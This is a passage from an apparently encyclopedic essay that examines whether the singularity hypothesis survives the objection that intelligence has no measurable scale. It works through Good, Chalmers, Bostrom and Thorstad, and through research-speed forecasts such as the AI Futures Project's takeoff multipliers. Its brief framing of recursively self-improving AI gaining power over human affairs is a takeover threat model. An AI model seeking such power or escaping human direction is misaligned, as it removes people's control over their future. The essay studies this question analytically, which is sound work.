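# Restating the singularity hypothesis in terms of research speed, task coverage and strategic power

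## What is the singularity hypothesis, and why does measuring intelligence threaten it?

The singularity hypothesis is the claim that artificial intelligence able to improve itself will grow in intelligence at an accelerating rate until human history changes fundamentally. Its supporters call the period of rapid growth an intelligence explosion. The feedback loop behind it, in which each generation of AI helps to build a more capable one, is called recursive self-improvement. David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, traces the name to a 1983 opinion article by the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, and credits a later article by Vinge and a 2005 book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil with spreading it. The statistician I. J. Good had already published the underlying argument in 1965.

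A claim about growth requires a way to compare amounts of whatever is growing. No agreed scale of intelligence covers people, mice and machines, so critics object that growth rates of intelligence are undefined. If "twice as intelligent" has no fixed meaning, neither does "doubling every year". One reply to this scale objection is to restate the hypothesis in terms of something people can count or compare, such as the speed of research, the share of tasks that AI performs, or who would prevail in a conflict. How much a restatement has to replace depends on which parts of the original hypothesis rely on a measure of intelligence.

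### Good's argument

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would then follow, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people ever need to make. Good wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design all later machines, and he declined to guess what principles they would use. Chalmers reports that Good predicted an ultraintelligent machine would exist by 2000.

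The definition contains no units. To apply it, one checks whether the machine is better than the best person at each activity, such as proving theorems, playing chess or designing circuits. Each answer is either "better" or "worse". Only the word "far" suggests a distance, and the definition doesn't specify how far.

The argument also needs a claim about pace to establish an "intelligence explosion". On its own, it implies only a sequence of machines, each a better designer than the one before, and that sequence could progress slowly. Each machine might take twice as long to design as its predecessor. Or the improvements might shrink, so that the machines keep improving forever without ever getting much better, though calling one improvement smaller than another already assumes some way of comparing them.

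Chalmers restates the argument using three terms. AI is artificial intelligence of at least average human level, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. Defining AI+ requires only a ranking, but defining AI++ requires comparing the sizes of two gaps, which a ranking does not provide. Chalmers acknowledges that the argument assumes that intelligence exists and can be compared between systems. He proceeds as if a measure existed, then asks later in the article whether the argument can do without one.

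### Three components, and two meanings of growth

David Thorstad (2024) gives the most careful statement of the claim about pace in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, where he argues against it. Following earlier writers, he takes any singularity hypothesis to name a quantity and hold that it will undergo accelerated growth, leading to a discontinuity in human history. In the version he discusses, the quantity is the general intelligence of artificial agents, which grows until human destiny is in the hands of machines "orders of magnitude more intelligent than ourselves".

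Thorstad distinguishes two meanings of "accelerated growth", one based on relative growth and the other on absolute growth. Relative growth is percentage change, so going from 1 to 2 units is the same growth as going from 2 to 4. Absolute growth is change in amount, so going from 1 to 2 is the same growth as going from 2 to 3. Exponential growth, in which a quantity rises by the same percentage every year, accelerates only in the absolute sense.

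Exponential growth can be slow. Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing at 2 percent a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and that even if it doubled every two years, this would take twenty years. Most authors therefore have something faster in mind, usually hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage growth rate itself keeps rising and the quantity approaches infinity at a fixed date.

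Thorstad's example comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) contains one of the leading defences of the hypothesis. In Bostrom's model intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. A simple equation yields a curve of just this shape:

dI/dt = aI + aI², with a = (ln 2)/18 per month

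Here I is intelligence as a multiple of its starting level. The term aI alone would double intelligence every 18 months. The term aI² starts out equal to aI, then outgrows it, and supplies the feedback. The solution is I = 1/(2^(1 − t/18) − 1), with t in months. Intelligence first doubles at about 7.5 months, then again at 12.2 and 14.9. The tenth doubling, which completes the thousandfold rise, comes at 17.97 months, less than a day before the curve becomes infinite.

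This growth also has to last. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and Thorstad cites a famous 1960 model that extrapolated the trend to an infinite population by 2026. In 2019, the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Thorstad thinks fast growth now is poor evidence that growth will continue across many orders of magnitude.

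### Bostrom's formula and its missing units

Behind Bostrom's model stands a general formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Thorstad explains optimization power as design effort weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the optimization power needed to change intelligence by one unit at the current margin. If optimization power stays high and recalcitrance stays low for long enough, an intelligence explosion results.

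The phrase "one unit of change" is the source of the problem. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Sebastian Benthall (2017) objects that Bostrom never defines intelligence in a way that can be quantified and gives no units for any of the three variables. Benthall then provisionally accepts the formula and shows that its predictions depend heavily on recalcitrance. Suppose that a system contributes effort in proportion to its intelligence and that outsiders add a fixed amount. If recalcitrance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, because the easy improvements are made first, intelligence eventually grows at a constant rate.

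Bostrom claimed less for his equations than his critics sometimes suppose. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply to a critical review of the book, quotes his remark that they are "intended for illustration only". It also cites his view that treating intelligence as one-dimensional is a simplification and that recalcitrance would stop being constant as a system neared the physical limits of information processing. Benthall's statement that Bostrom never mentions rising recalcitrance is therefore too strong. Bostrom also has his own version of the scale objection. He writes that if we learned that a future AI would have an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do, since it might be a bundle of special-purpose algorithms for solving test questions.

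### Ordinal scales, ratio scales and a chess rating

The terms needed to state the objection exactly come from psychology. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) classified scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing information. An ordinal scale, like the hardness scale for minerals, gives only a ranking, so any relabelling that keeps the order is as good as the original. On an interval scale, differences also have meaning, but the zero is a convention. Celsius is an interval scale, so it is meaningless to call 20 degrees twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale, like length or duration, has a true zero, so "twice as long" is true in both inches and centimetres. Stevens classed intelligence tests as ordinal scales intended to approximate interval scales.

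Statisticians have disputed the scheme ever since. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson object to using it to guide the design of statistical software. The scale objection depends on only a modest part of the scheme, the principle that if a harmless relabelling turns a true claim into a false one, the claim was about the labels.

The same improvement can be linear or exponential depending on the scale used to measure it, as chess ratings show. The Elo system rates players by their results, and the difference between two ratings determines the odds between them. A lead of d points means odds of 10^(d/400) to 1, counting a draw as half a win. If a player starts level with an opponent whose strength never changes and then gains 100 points a year, the player's rating grows linearly. The odds, however, multiply by 10^(100/400), or about 1.78,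 every year, reaching 10 to 1 after four years and 100 to 1 after eight.

Chess at least has two well-behaved scales to choose between. If intelligence can only be ranked, any scale that preserves the order is equally valid. For example, we can relabel each level of intelligence I on Bostrom's curve as J = 1 − log₂(1 + 1/I). A higher I always gets a higher J, so the rankings stay the same. The starting level becomes 0, infinity becomes 1, and the explosion becomes the straight line J = t/18, with t in months. Recalcitrance now rises steeply, because the system applies ever more effort for the same monthly gain in J. Bostrom's constant recalcitrance and the rising recalcitrance that Benthall sets against it can therefore describe the same machine.

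A machine reaches any given level on the same day under either set of labels. If some level lies above every human being, the month in which a machine passes it is a matter of fact. A threshold claim, which holds that a system will pass a named level of ability by a given time, therefore needs only an ordinal scale. Good's definition is of this kind. A claim about relative growth needs a ratio scale, and a claim about absolute acceleration needs at least an interval scale.

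### Evidence against the hypothesis needs a scale too

One of Thorstad's five reasons for doubting the singularity hypothesis is empirical. He argues that exponential growth in computing capacity has produced linear gains at best on almost any performance metric. If intelligence had grown in proportion to computing capacity, the hypothesis would require only that current trends continue.

His main source is *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), in which Thompson, Ge and Manso compared computing power with performance in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. They assembled a record of chess programs from 1957 to 2019, in which performance rose by an average of 37.6 Elo points a year while computing power grew by 38 percent a year. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more Elo points in chess and 246 more in Go.

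In rating points, exponential growth in computing produced linear growth in performance, as Thorstad reads it. But a gain of 37.6 points multiplies the odds against a fixed opponent by about 1.24, so the programs' odds grew exponentially, by some 24 percent a year. Thorstad's "linear at best" is therefore wrong for performance in odds. Performance still grows more slowly than the computing behind it, as he argues, because a tenfold increase in computing raises the odds only about fourfold.

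Some of the other measures have a maximum value, so they cannot grow exponentially for long, however much the systems improve. Thompson and colleagues score protein folding on a scale from 0 to 100, on which a tenfold increase in computing adds 6.7 points, and they measure oil exploration by the share of drilling that succeeds.

Thorstad invites defenders who dislike these metrics to supply others that show consistent exponential increase, and says that nobody has yet supplied a plausible one. Chess odds technically meet this request, but they are a poor measure of intelligence, since a program whose odds against the same club player double from 1,000:1 to 2,000:1 has hardly become twice as clever. But it is unclear why rating points would be a better measure. Until someone gives a reason to prefer one scale, the chess record cannot show whether intelligence grows linearly as computing grows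 exponentially.

Thorstad comes closest to the scale objection in an example about transistors. The best circuits held 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to hardware capacity, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in those fifty years. He expects many readers to find that implausible.

He does not reject the concept of intelligence. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent notion, and that the general intelligence of artificial agents may come meaningfully close to that of humans. He suggests quantifying it with the computer scientist François Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, but leaves readers free to substitute another. Most of his case concerns other obstacles to growth and the burden of proof for so strong a claim.

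He makes a narrower request. Defenders who say that intelligence has grown 33 million-fold, or will grow a thousandfold, should first specify a sense of intelligence in which the claim is meaningful. They should then explain why, as the hypothesis requires, more intelligence in that sense would bring a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, and why an agent with several orders of magnitude more of it would have "impressive and godlike powers". Clarity and explanation are hard to achieve together. Transistor counts, for example, are a perfectly clear measure, but they don't explain why more transistors would bring either the proportional increase or the godlike powers.

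MIRI's reply gives a partial answer, using the example of a Sumerian merchant who sees writing spread and predicts that "society's knowledge level" will rise at an accelerating pace and transform human life. The prediction is good even though the merchant has no unit of knowledge. On this view, a vague word is better than a precise metric that overstates what anyone knows. The analogy is fair, but it supports claims about a change's direction and eventual importance, not about whether it will take months. The merchant would have been equally right whether the transformation took fifty years or five thousand, while Bostrom holds that the passage to superintelligence will very probably take between minutes and years.

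### Four tests for a restatement

To replace the original, a version of the singularity hypothesis that doesn't refer to intelligence has to supply four things, namely Thorstad's three components and the mechanism that Good took for granted.

1. A defined quantity. Two people who know the facts about two AI systems, or about two years, should be able to agree on which has more of it. A restatement that speaks of doublings needs a ratio scale as well, whereas a threshold claim does not.

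2. A feedback loop. More of the quantity must make that same quantity grow faster. Chess ratings fail here, since a program that plays better chess is no better at writing chess programs. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence explosion microeconomics*, takes the key issue to be the returns on cognitive reinvestment, which is to say how much further ability a system gains by putting the ability it has into improving itself. A loop with poor returns is still a loop, but it dies away.

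3. Growth sustained over a large range. World population had a true zero and an obvious loop, because more people have more children, and the growth slowed anyway. Advocates of the hypothesis whom Thorstad cites set their minimum at two to three orders of magnitude beyond the human level. One quick doubling falls far short of that.

4. A historic consequence. There must be a reason why growth in this particular quantity would change who or what directs human affairs. The 33 million-fold rise in transistor counts, clearly defined and kept up for half a century, did not by itself put machines in charge of anything.

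## Can the argument be made without assuming a measure of intelligence?

Chalmers anticipated the scale objection. In "The Intelligence Explosion Without Intelligence", a short section of his 2010 article, he tries to derive an explosion without assuming that intelligence is a single thing or that it can be measured. He keeps the structure of his main argument and replaces only the quantity that grows.

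### The argument with intelligence in it

The main argument uses the three levels AI, AI+ and AI++, which run from average human intelligence to far beyond the most intelligent human. It has three premises:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He qualifies each premise with "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop.

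He supports premise 1 by arguing that the brain is a machine, which people will eventually be able to emulate. He adds that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people should be able to produce it faster. For premise 2 he relies on extendible methods, meaning methods that people can easily improve. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible. Machine learning probably is, because people who reach AI with a learning algorithm can then improve the algorithm.

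Premise 3 is Good's argument in a stricter form. Call the first AI+ system AI₁ and its creator AI₀, and let δ be the difference in intelligence between them. If AI₁ can create a system that exceeds it by at least δ, and that system can do the same, and so on, the line of machines eventually reaches AI++. Each step relies on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. For example, if one designer is 10 percent more intelligent than another, the best machine it can build must be at least 10 percent more intelligent than the other's best.

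Chalmers calls this the most crucial assumption in the argument and names several ways it could fail. There may be an upper limit to intelligence, or more intelligent systems may not be better designers. Returns may also diminish, so that a 10 percent gain leads to a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. The total gain would then be only about 21 percent, however many generations there are.

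He also concedes a version of the scale objection. If the argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, he writes, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore restricts the argument to measures that agree well enough with our intuitions about intelligence. A critic who doubts that we have reliable intuitions about ratios of intelligence will not accept that restriction.

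### Replacing intelligence with G and H

Many psychologists believe in general intelligence, or g, a single factor that correlates with many cognitive abilities in people. Others deny that any one thing deserves to be called intelligence, or doubt that the concept applies to machines. Abilities that correlate in people also might not correlate in machines.

Chalmers avoids taking a side by referring only to cognitive capacities, meaning specific abilities that we can compare between systems. One capacity, G, must be self-amplifying, meaning that systems with more G are proportionately better at creating systems with G. Another capacity, H, is one we care about, and it rises when G rises far enough. In the main argument, intelligence served as both G and H. In his example, G is programming ability and H is some specific reasoning ability. People can plausibly create systems that program better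 than they do, those systems can create others that program better still, and reasoning ability would rise along with programming ability.

The formal version depends on five definitions:

- A parameter is a function that assigns a positive number to every cognitive system. It measures a capacity if one system gets a higher number than another exactly when it has more of the capacity.
- G strictly tracks H if, whenever system a scores higher than system b on G, H(a)/H(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b). Doubling G then at least doubles H.
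- G loosely tracks H if, for every value y of H, there is a value x of G such that every system above x on G is above y on H, and some system is in fact above x. A large enough increase in G then guarantees any given level of H, but the increase may have to be enormous.
- G′ (read "G prime") is the capacity to create systems with G. A system's G′ is the highest G that it could give to a system of its own making.
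- G is self-amplifying, relative to a given system, if that system's G′ is higher than its G and if G strictly tracks G′ in every system downstream. A system is downstream if a chain of creations leads to it, with G rising at every link.

The argument now has two premises: (i) G is self-amplifying relative to us, and (ii) G loosely tracks H downstream from us. Chalmers concludes that, absent defeaters, both G and H will rise far beyond human levels.

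To prove this, suppose our own G is 100 and the best system we can create has a G of 110. The ratio, which Chalmers again calls δ, is 1.1. By strict tracking, the new system's G′ must be at least 1.1 times ours, so it can create a system with a G of at least 121. That system can create one with at least 133.1, and after n generations G is at least 100 × 1.1ⁿ. This eventually exceeds any number we choose, and by premise (ii) H does too.

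Chalmers then weakens the assumptions. The tracking relations need to hold only among systems of some particular type, such as one family of designs, as long as those systems can create more of the same type. The process also does not have to continue forever. If a hundredfold increase in G counts as far beyond the human level, the number of generations needed is the logarithm of 100 to base δ. With gains of 10 percent per generation, that comes to 49 generations. If H gets far beyond the human level only after a thousandfold increase in G, it takes 73.

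### Strict tracking still needs a ratio scale

These definitions set different standards. A parameter measures a capacity if it ranks systems correctly, so an ordinal scale is enough. Strict tracking compares ratios, which have a fixed meaning only on a ratio scale. Chalmers doesn't work through the consequences, but a small example shows them.

Suppose system a has a G of 2 and system b has a G of 4. The best machine that a can build scores 4, and the best that b can build scores 8. G doubles from a to b and so does G′, so strict tracking holds. If we replace every score with its base-2 logarithm, the ranking stays the same, so by Chalmers's definition the new numbers measure the same capacity. But a and b now score 1 and 2, and the best machines they can build score 2 and 3. G still doubles, but G′ rises only 1.5-fold, so strict tracking fails even though the machines are the same.

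Chalmers mentions in passing that, to fix this, one might also require degrees of G to correspond to degrees of the capacity "in some formal or intuitive sense". That would rule out one of the two sets of numbers, but someone has to decide which. For programming ability, this means explaining what makes one programmer twice as good as another.

Chalmers has therefore moved the scale objection from intelligence to G, where it may be easier to answer. We can time two programmers on the same job, or count how many jobs each completes in a week, whereas nobody has a comparable way of calculating the ratio of one intelligence to another. But different tests would give different ratios, and a programmer who finishes easy jobs twice as fast may be no better on hard ones. A defender of the argument would have to choose a test and show that strict tracking holds on it.

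### What a ranking alone can support

In a passage that Chalmers quotes in his reply to commentators, the AI researcher Drew McDermott objects to premise 3 of the main argument on the grounds that the increases from one machine to the next could shrink exponentially, in which case the series would reach a limit. Chalmers answers that his definitions exclude this, because each machine must exceed the one before by at least δ. His answer is logically correct, but as he acknowledges, it doesn't settle whether real machines could keep producing gains of that size.

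The size of a gain has no fixed meaning if we have only a ranking, though the exchange assumes it does. For example, a line of machines might have scores of 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, where each gain is half the one before. The scores approach 2 but never reach it, as in McDermott's objection. Relabelling each score x as 1/(2 − x) keeps the ranking the same but changes the scores to 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, which grow without limit.

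| Generation | Original score, x | Relabelled score, 1/(2 − x) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 4 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 8 |
| 5 | 1.9375 | 16 |

A higher original score always gives a higher relabelled score, so the ranking is the same. But the relabelled scores double with each generation, as Chalmers's argument requires. If only the ranking is meaningful, McDermott's stalled series and Chalmers's explosion can be the same series of machines.

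As with the relabelled version of Bostrom's curve, the labels don't affect whether the machines pass a particular level. Suppose that writing a reliable operating system unaided takes a score of 1.9. The fifth generation is the first to reach that score. On the relabelled scale the task takes a score of 10, and the fifth generation is still the first to reach it. Now suppose that a harder task takes a score of 2. No generation ever reaches that score, and relabelling doesn't change this. The formula 1/(2 − x) has no value at 2, and any other formula that preserved the ranking would have to put the harder task above every machine in the line.

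With only a ranking, we can still claim that people can create a machine better than themselves at G, and that each machine can create a better one. But these machines might never pass a given level, because their improvements could approach a ceiling below it. In Chalmers's proof, strict tracking excludes such a ceiling. Without a ratio scale, a defender has to argue separately that no ceiling lies below the level that matters, and can then conclude only that machines will pass that level.

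Premise (ii) survives this change better than premise (i). For a given level of H, loose tracking requires only that there be some level of G above which every system has at least that much H. This requires ranking systems by G and by H, but no ratios. But premise (ii) also becomes harder to take for granted. We could label any endlessly improving line of machines 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and so satisfy premise (i) for that line by choice of labels, provided that no other system outranks the whole line. We could infer nothing about H from a high G on such a scale. The machines could improve at programming forever and still fall short of the reasoning ability we care about.

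The philosopher Daniel Dennett raised a related worry, that any measure of intelligence devised by humans would be too human-centred and would distort what it was meant to measure. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something humans care about, so the conclusion would still matter. This is a good reply if the conclusion is that machines will pass a level people care about. It doesn't help with the claim that they will do so at an accelerating rate, because the acceleration could still be an effect of the measure.

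### Finding a G that amplifies itself

Chalmers's proof applies to any G that satisfies the premises, and he doesn't commit himself to one. This makes the argument very general, but it gives us no reason to expect an explosion until someone names a G and shows that the premises hold for it. Without that step, the same reasoning would prove too much. Chalmers repeats a parody suggested by a teacher in the audience at a discussion in Berkeley. Define a "superteacher" as someone we teach to teach better than any existing teacher. Since teaching teachers is one kind of teaching, a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion.

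Nobody expects a teaching explosion, so one of the premises must fail when G is teaching ability. Chalmers doubts that we could teach a superteacher, and he doubts that a teacher who is 10 percent better can make pupils 10 percent better at teaching. He suggests that the limits of the human brain may make returns diminish, and each new class of pupils does start with much the same brains as the last. A designer of machines doesn't face that limit, because it can change the hardware and the learning algorithm as well as the lessons. But the absence of one obstacle isn't evidence that better designers build proportionately better designers.

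Chalmers's only example as evidence is Alan Turing. He argues that relatively small differences in design capacity, such as that between Turing and an average human, seem to lead to large differences in what people design, such as that between a computer and "nothing of importance". Thorstad objects that this is a single point from the very beginning of computing, before researchers had used up the easy discoveries. Sceptics can accept that the proportionality thesis held then, but they deny that it will keep holding through many rounds of self-improvement.

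Thorstad also charges Chalmers with confusing intelligence and design capacity. He argues that plenty of people alive in Turing's day surpassed him in intelligence yet came nowhere near him as designers of intelligent machines. If so, the Turing example doesn't show that more intelligence brings proportionately more design capacity.

Chalmers can respond by dropping intelligence from the example, as he does in the G and H version. Thorstad allows that arguments for the singularity hypothesis may be restated without general intelligence, but he thinks the Turing example still fails when both sides of the comparison are design capacities. It isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything, or that Turing was only slightly better at design than the average person, since his work looks like evidence that he was far better.

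Thorstad's charge is hard to answer, and the scale objection weakens the example further. To call one difference small and another large, we need to measure both on the same scale. Strict tracking meets this requirement, because G and G′ are both in units of G. But "nothing of importance" would presumably score zero, and a ratio with a denominator of zero is undefined. We therefore cannot infer from the example whether a designer with twice the G of another can build systems with twice the G.

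Chalmers has a better case against a low ceiling. In his reply, he argues that computational space is vast and that it would be extremely surprising if evolution had come close to its limits. He also considers whether machines could get stuck at a point where no small change is an improvement. He thinks this less likely because there are so many directions in which to change a design, and because designers can jump to a promising design some distance away, which evolution cannot easily do.

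We need only be able to rank designs to conclude that better ones exist, so the argument doesn't require a ratio scale. It gives weaker support to the claim that any particular line of machines would find those designs, since a design can be possible and still be beyond every designer in the line. Chalmers admits that he has no knockdown argument that AI++ is possible. He calls it a mild disappointment that none of the 26 contributions to the symposium on his article focused on the proportionality thesis, on which he thinks the prospects for a full-blown singularity may largely depend.

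### Whether anything important rises with G

Even if G explodes, other capacities might not increase with it. Chalmers calls this a correlation obstacle. Programming ability, for example, might amplify itself without any matching gain in the ability to solve scientific or social problems, wage war or make peace. Most of the capacities we care about don't amplify themselves, so they will explode only if they increase with something that does. He thinks such a correlation is more plausible for the ability to do science than for the capacity to be happy.

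He answers by loosening the connection once more, so that G need only track H′, the capacity to create systems with H. Better designers may be better at designing happy systems even if they are not happier themselves. Happiness could then explode among these additional systems, if the designers choose to create them.

This works better for some capacities than for others. A programmer who knows nothing about chemistry could write a program that predicts how molecules behave and check its predictions against experiments. It's less clear how the same programmer would create a system with good political judgement, since the results may take decades and people will disagree about whether they were good. Chalmers calls the extent of the correlations a substantive open question, though he suspects that enough capacities will correlate to make any explosion an interesting one. He notes that correlations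 among human abilities are weak evidence because they may not hold in artificial systems.

*The singularity overview and framework* (2012), a blog post, accepts Chalmers's point that it doesn't matter whether a truly general capacity called intelligence exists. It puts more weight on the relationship between intelligence and power, the capacity to act in the real world. Someone might be extremely intelligent and have no power at all. In Chalmers's terms, power is one candidate for H, and perhaps the one that matters most to people who worry about machines taking over. A machine would need resources and opportunities as well as cognitive capacities to acquire power, so loose tracking is especially doubtful here.

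Chalmers thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational, meaning that people or machines will be able to create better systems but decide not to. He expects these defeaters to be a more serious obstacle than correlation or diminishing returns.

### Generations are not years

The proof's conclusion is that G will pass any given level after enough generations, but like Good's argument, the proof doesn't specify how long a generation takes. Suppose G doubles with every generation, the first generation takes a year, and each later one takes twice as long as the one before. G's average rise per year then stays the same, and G takes more than a century to grow a hundredfold.

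Chalmers agrees that timing matters. The economist Robin Hanson called the conclusion of the main argument too weak to be significant, because other sources of growth would eventually produce AI++ anyway. One of these is the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores of about three points per decade. Chalmers replied that Hanson ignored the "crucial temporal element", since three centuries at that rate would add only 90 points, which might amount to AI+ but not AI++.

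For the main argument, Chalmers gets the temporal element from an additional premise, that AI+ systems will run on much faster hardware than the human brain. His example combines an intelligence explosion with what he calls a speed explosion. Each machine takes two years of its own working time to produce a successor that is 10 percent more intelligent and twice as fast. By an ordinary clock, the first step takes two years, the next one year, and the next six months, so infinitely many generations fit into four years. He notes that the laws of physics would prevent the process from continuing indefinitely.

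In this example, intelligence increases by a steady 10 percent per generation, so all of the acceleration comes from the doubling of speed, which Chalmers treats as conceptually independent of intelligence. The scale objection also does not apply to speed if we define speed as the time taken to do a fixed piece of work, because time has a ratio scale.

In his reply to McDermott, Chalmers argues that speed and numbers might be nearly enough on their own, even if human thinking is already close to the best possible. He imagines a being that achieves in one second as much as the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, achieved with hundreds of geniuses over five years. It would work about 158 million times as fast as the whole project. Chalmers says that it would be many levels beyond us, and that the gap would be at least as large as the one between humans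 and dogs, if not humans and mice. We could measure the difference in speed by timing the work, but we have no agreed way to check the comparison with dogs.

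## How can research speed be defined without a scale of intelligence?

Chalmers's Manhattan Project example is measurable because we can compare two speeds by timing the same piece of work twice. Research as a whole is harder to time because nobody makes the same series of discoveries twice. Forecasters instead estimate how long the same progress would have taken without AI. If researchers using AI achieve in one year what would otherwise have taken them five, the research-speed multiplier is 5. The singularity hypothesis then becomes the claim that more capable AI will speed up the research that makes AI more capable, so the multiplier will keep rising until decades or centuries of progress fit into a year.

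### Forecasts of the multiplier

The most detailed forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligent AI arrives at the end of 2027. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), written for that scenario, imagines the leading AI company under two conditions. In one, the company uses AI to speed up its research as normal. In the other, it may not use any AI from after 2024 for research. The multiplier is N if the company needs N weeks in the second condition to make as much progress as it makes in one week in the first.

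The definition covers only algorithmic progress, which means getting more capability out of the same amount of computing power, so the company cannot significantly increase its computing power in either condition. AI can still play a "static role" in the second condition, for example as the subject of an experiment or as a source of training data.

The forecast estimates the multiplier at four milestones and how long people would take to get from each milestone to the next without AI's help. All the figures assume that the first milestone arrives in March 2027 and that computing power for training stays fixed.

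| Milestone | Multiplier | Median time to the next milestone, people only | Median forecast time with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superhuman coder: does the best coder's work on AI research, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | 5 | 4 years (with a 15% chance of no gap at all) | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher: does the same for all of the best AI researcher's work | 25 | 19 years | 0.3 years |
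| Superintelligent AI researcher: vastly better than the best human researcher | 250 | 95 years | 0.16 years |
| Artificial superintelligence: vastly better than the best person at every cognitive task | 2,000 | – | – |

The last column follows almost entirely from the two before it. Suppose the multiplier rises from 25 to 250 over the 19 years' worth of work between the second and third milestones, growing by the same percentage for each year's worth of work. That work then takes 19 × (1/25 − 1/250)/ln 10 years, or about three and a half months. The human-only times add up to well over a century, as *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a critique of the forecast, points out, but with the multipliers the work takes about a year.

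The multipliers are mostly guesses, as Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge. They tried three methods for the superhuman AI researcher. Multiplying the gains from each way such a system might help gave 417, which they put aside because it "feels too high". Another method used informal polls that asked researchers how much they would slow down with a tenth of the computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland inferred that researchers working 30 times as fast on the same hardware would make progress about 7 times as fast. Adjusting for the number of AI copies, their skill and their lack of diversity gave 26. Adjusting the results of a survey of five current or former employees of leading AI companies gave 24.

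The tenfold jump from 25 to 250 has a similar basis. Eight current or former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind estimated how much faster research would go if everyone were as good as the company's best researcher rather than its median one. The median answer was about sixfold, of which a factor of 3.25 came from research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Kokotajlo and Lifland define a superintelligent AI researcher as being above the best person by twice the gap between the best and median researchers, and 3.25 squared is roughly 10.

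The critique's title refers to a rule about speeding up one part of a process. If a tenth of the work goes no faster, the whole can go at most ten times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that the rule applies to a fixed list of tasks, whereas AI could change the list. Even if running experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI doesn't speed it up, AI that chose much better experiments could more than double the pace of research. They are right about the definition, because the multiplier compares how far research gets, not how quickly anyone completes a set of tasks. Their reply leaves open how much better than people AI could become at choosing experiments. On that question they have little besides the eight answers and an argument that human ability is unlikely to be near the limit.

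AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published in December, puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the April model did, largely because the forecasters lowered their estimates of how much AI speeds up research before that point. Lifland gave a 30 percent chance that superintelligence would follow within a year of full coding automation, and a 60 percent chance within three years.

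The newer model estimates when coding will be fully automated by extrapolating AI systems' time horizon, which is the length of task they complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), published by METR, which measures time horizons, warns that a single parameter could move the date from 2028 to 2049. This parameter determines whether the time horizon grows faster than exponentially. The paper suggests that time horizon may be too poorly defined to settle the parameter's value, and that even rough estimates of how much AI speeds up work would narrow the range more.

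### A century in a decade, and two years in one

The philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse apply the idea to all of science and technology in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They ask readers to imagine that all the developments they would expect by 2125, if progress continued at roughly the rate of the past century, happen within ten years. This is an average multiplier of 10. They estimate that total research effort would have to rise about 600-fold over the decade, or nearly double every year, because discoveries get harder to make and researchers duplicate one another's work.

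They expect AI to supply far more than that. In their conservative scenario for the ten years after AI matches human research effort, total effort rises ten-million-fold, enough for more than three hundred years of progress at the current pace. Experiments and equipment would slow research, so they allow for a further tenfold increase in the effort required. They still consider a century of progress in a decade more likely than not.

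AI developers can use a multiplier to define the level of capability that triggers precautions. Anthropic sets such a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks from AI. AI crosses the threshold if it can "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress or the productivity of researchers. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities.

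The two readings differ substantially because AI also improves when companies use more computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute about half of current progress to growth in the computing power used for training. If that half continued at its usual rate, the other half would have to go three times as fast to double the total, so a multiplier of 3 on their definition would correspond to 2 on Anthropic's. This calculation assumes that the two halves can be added together, which already requires some scale of progress. A figure such as "2x" is hard to interpret without knowing what is speeding up and compared with what.

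### Why relabelling leaves the multiplier unchanged

Kokotajlo and Lifland's multiplier can serve as an answer to the scale objection, though they don't offer it as one. The argument that follows is a reconstruction, not theirs.

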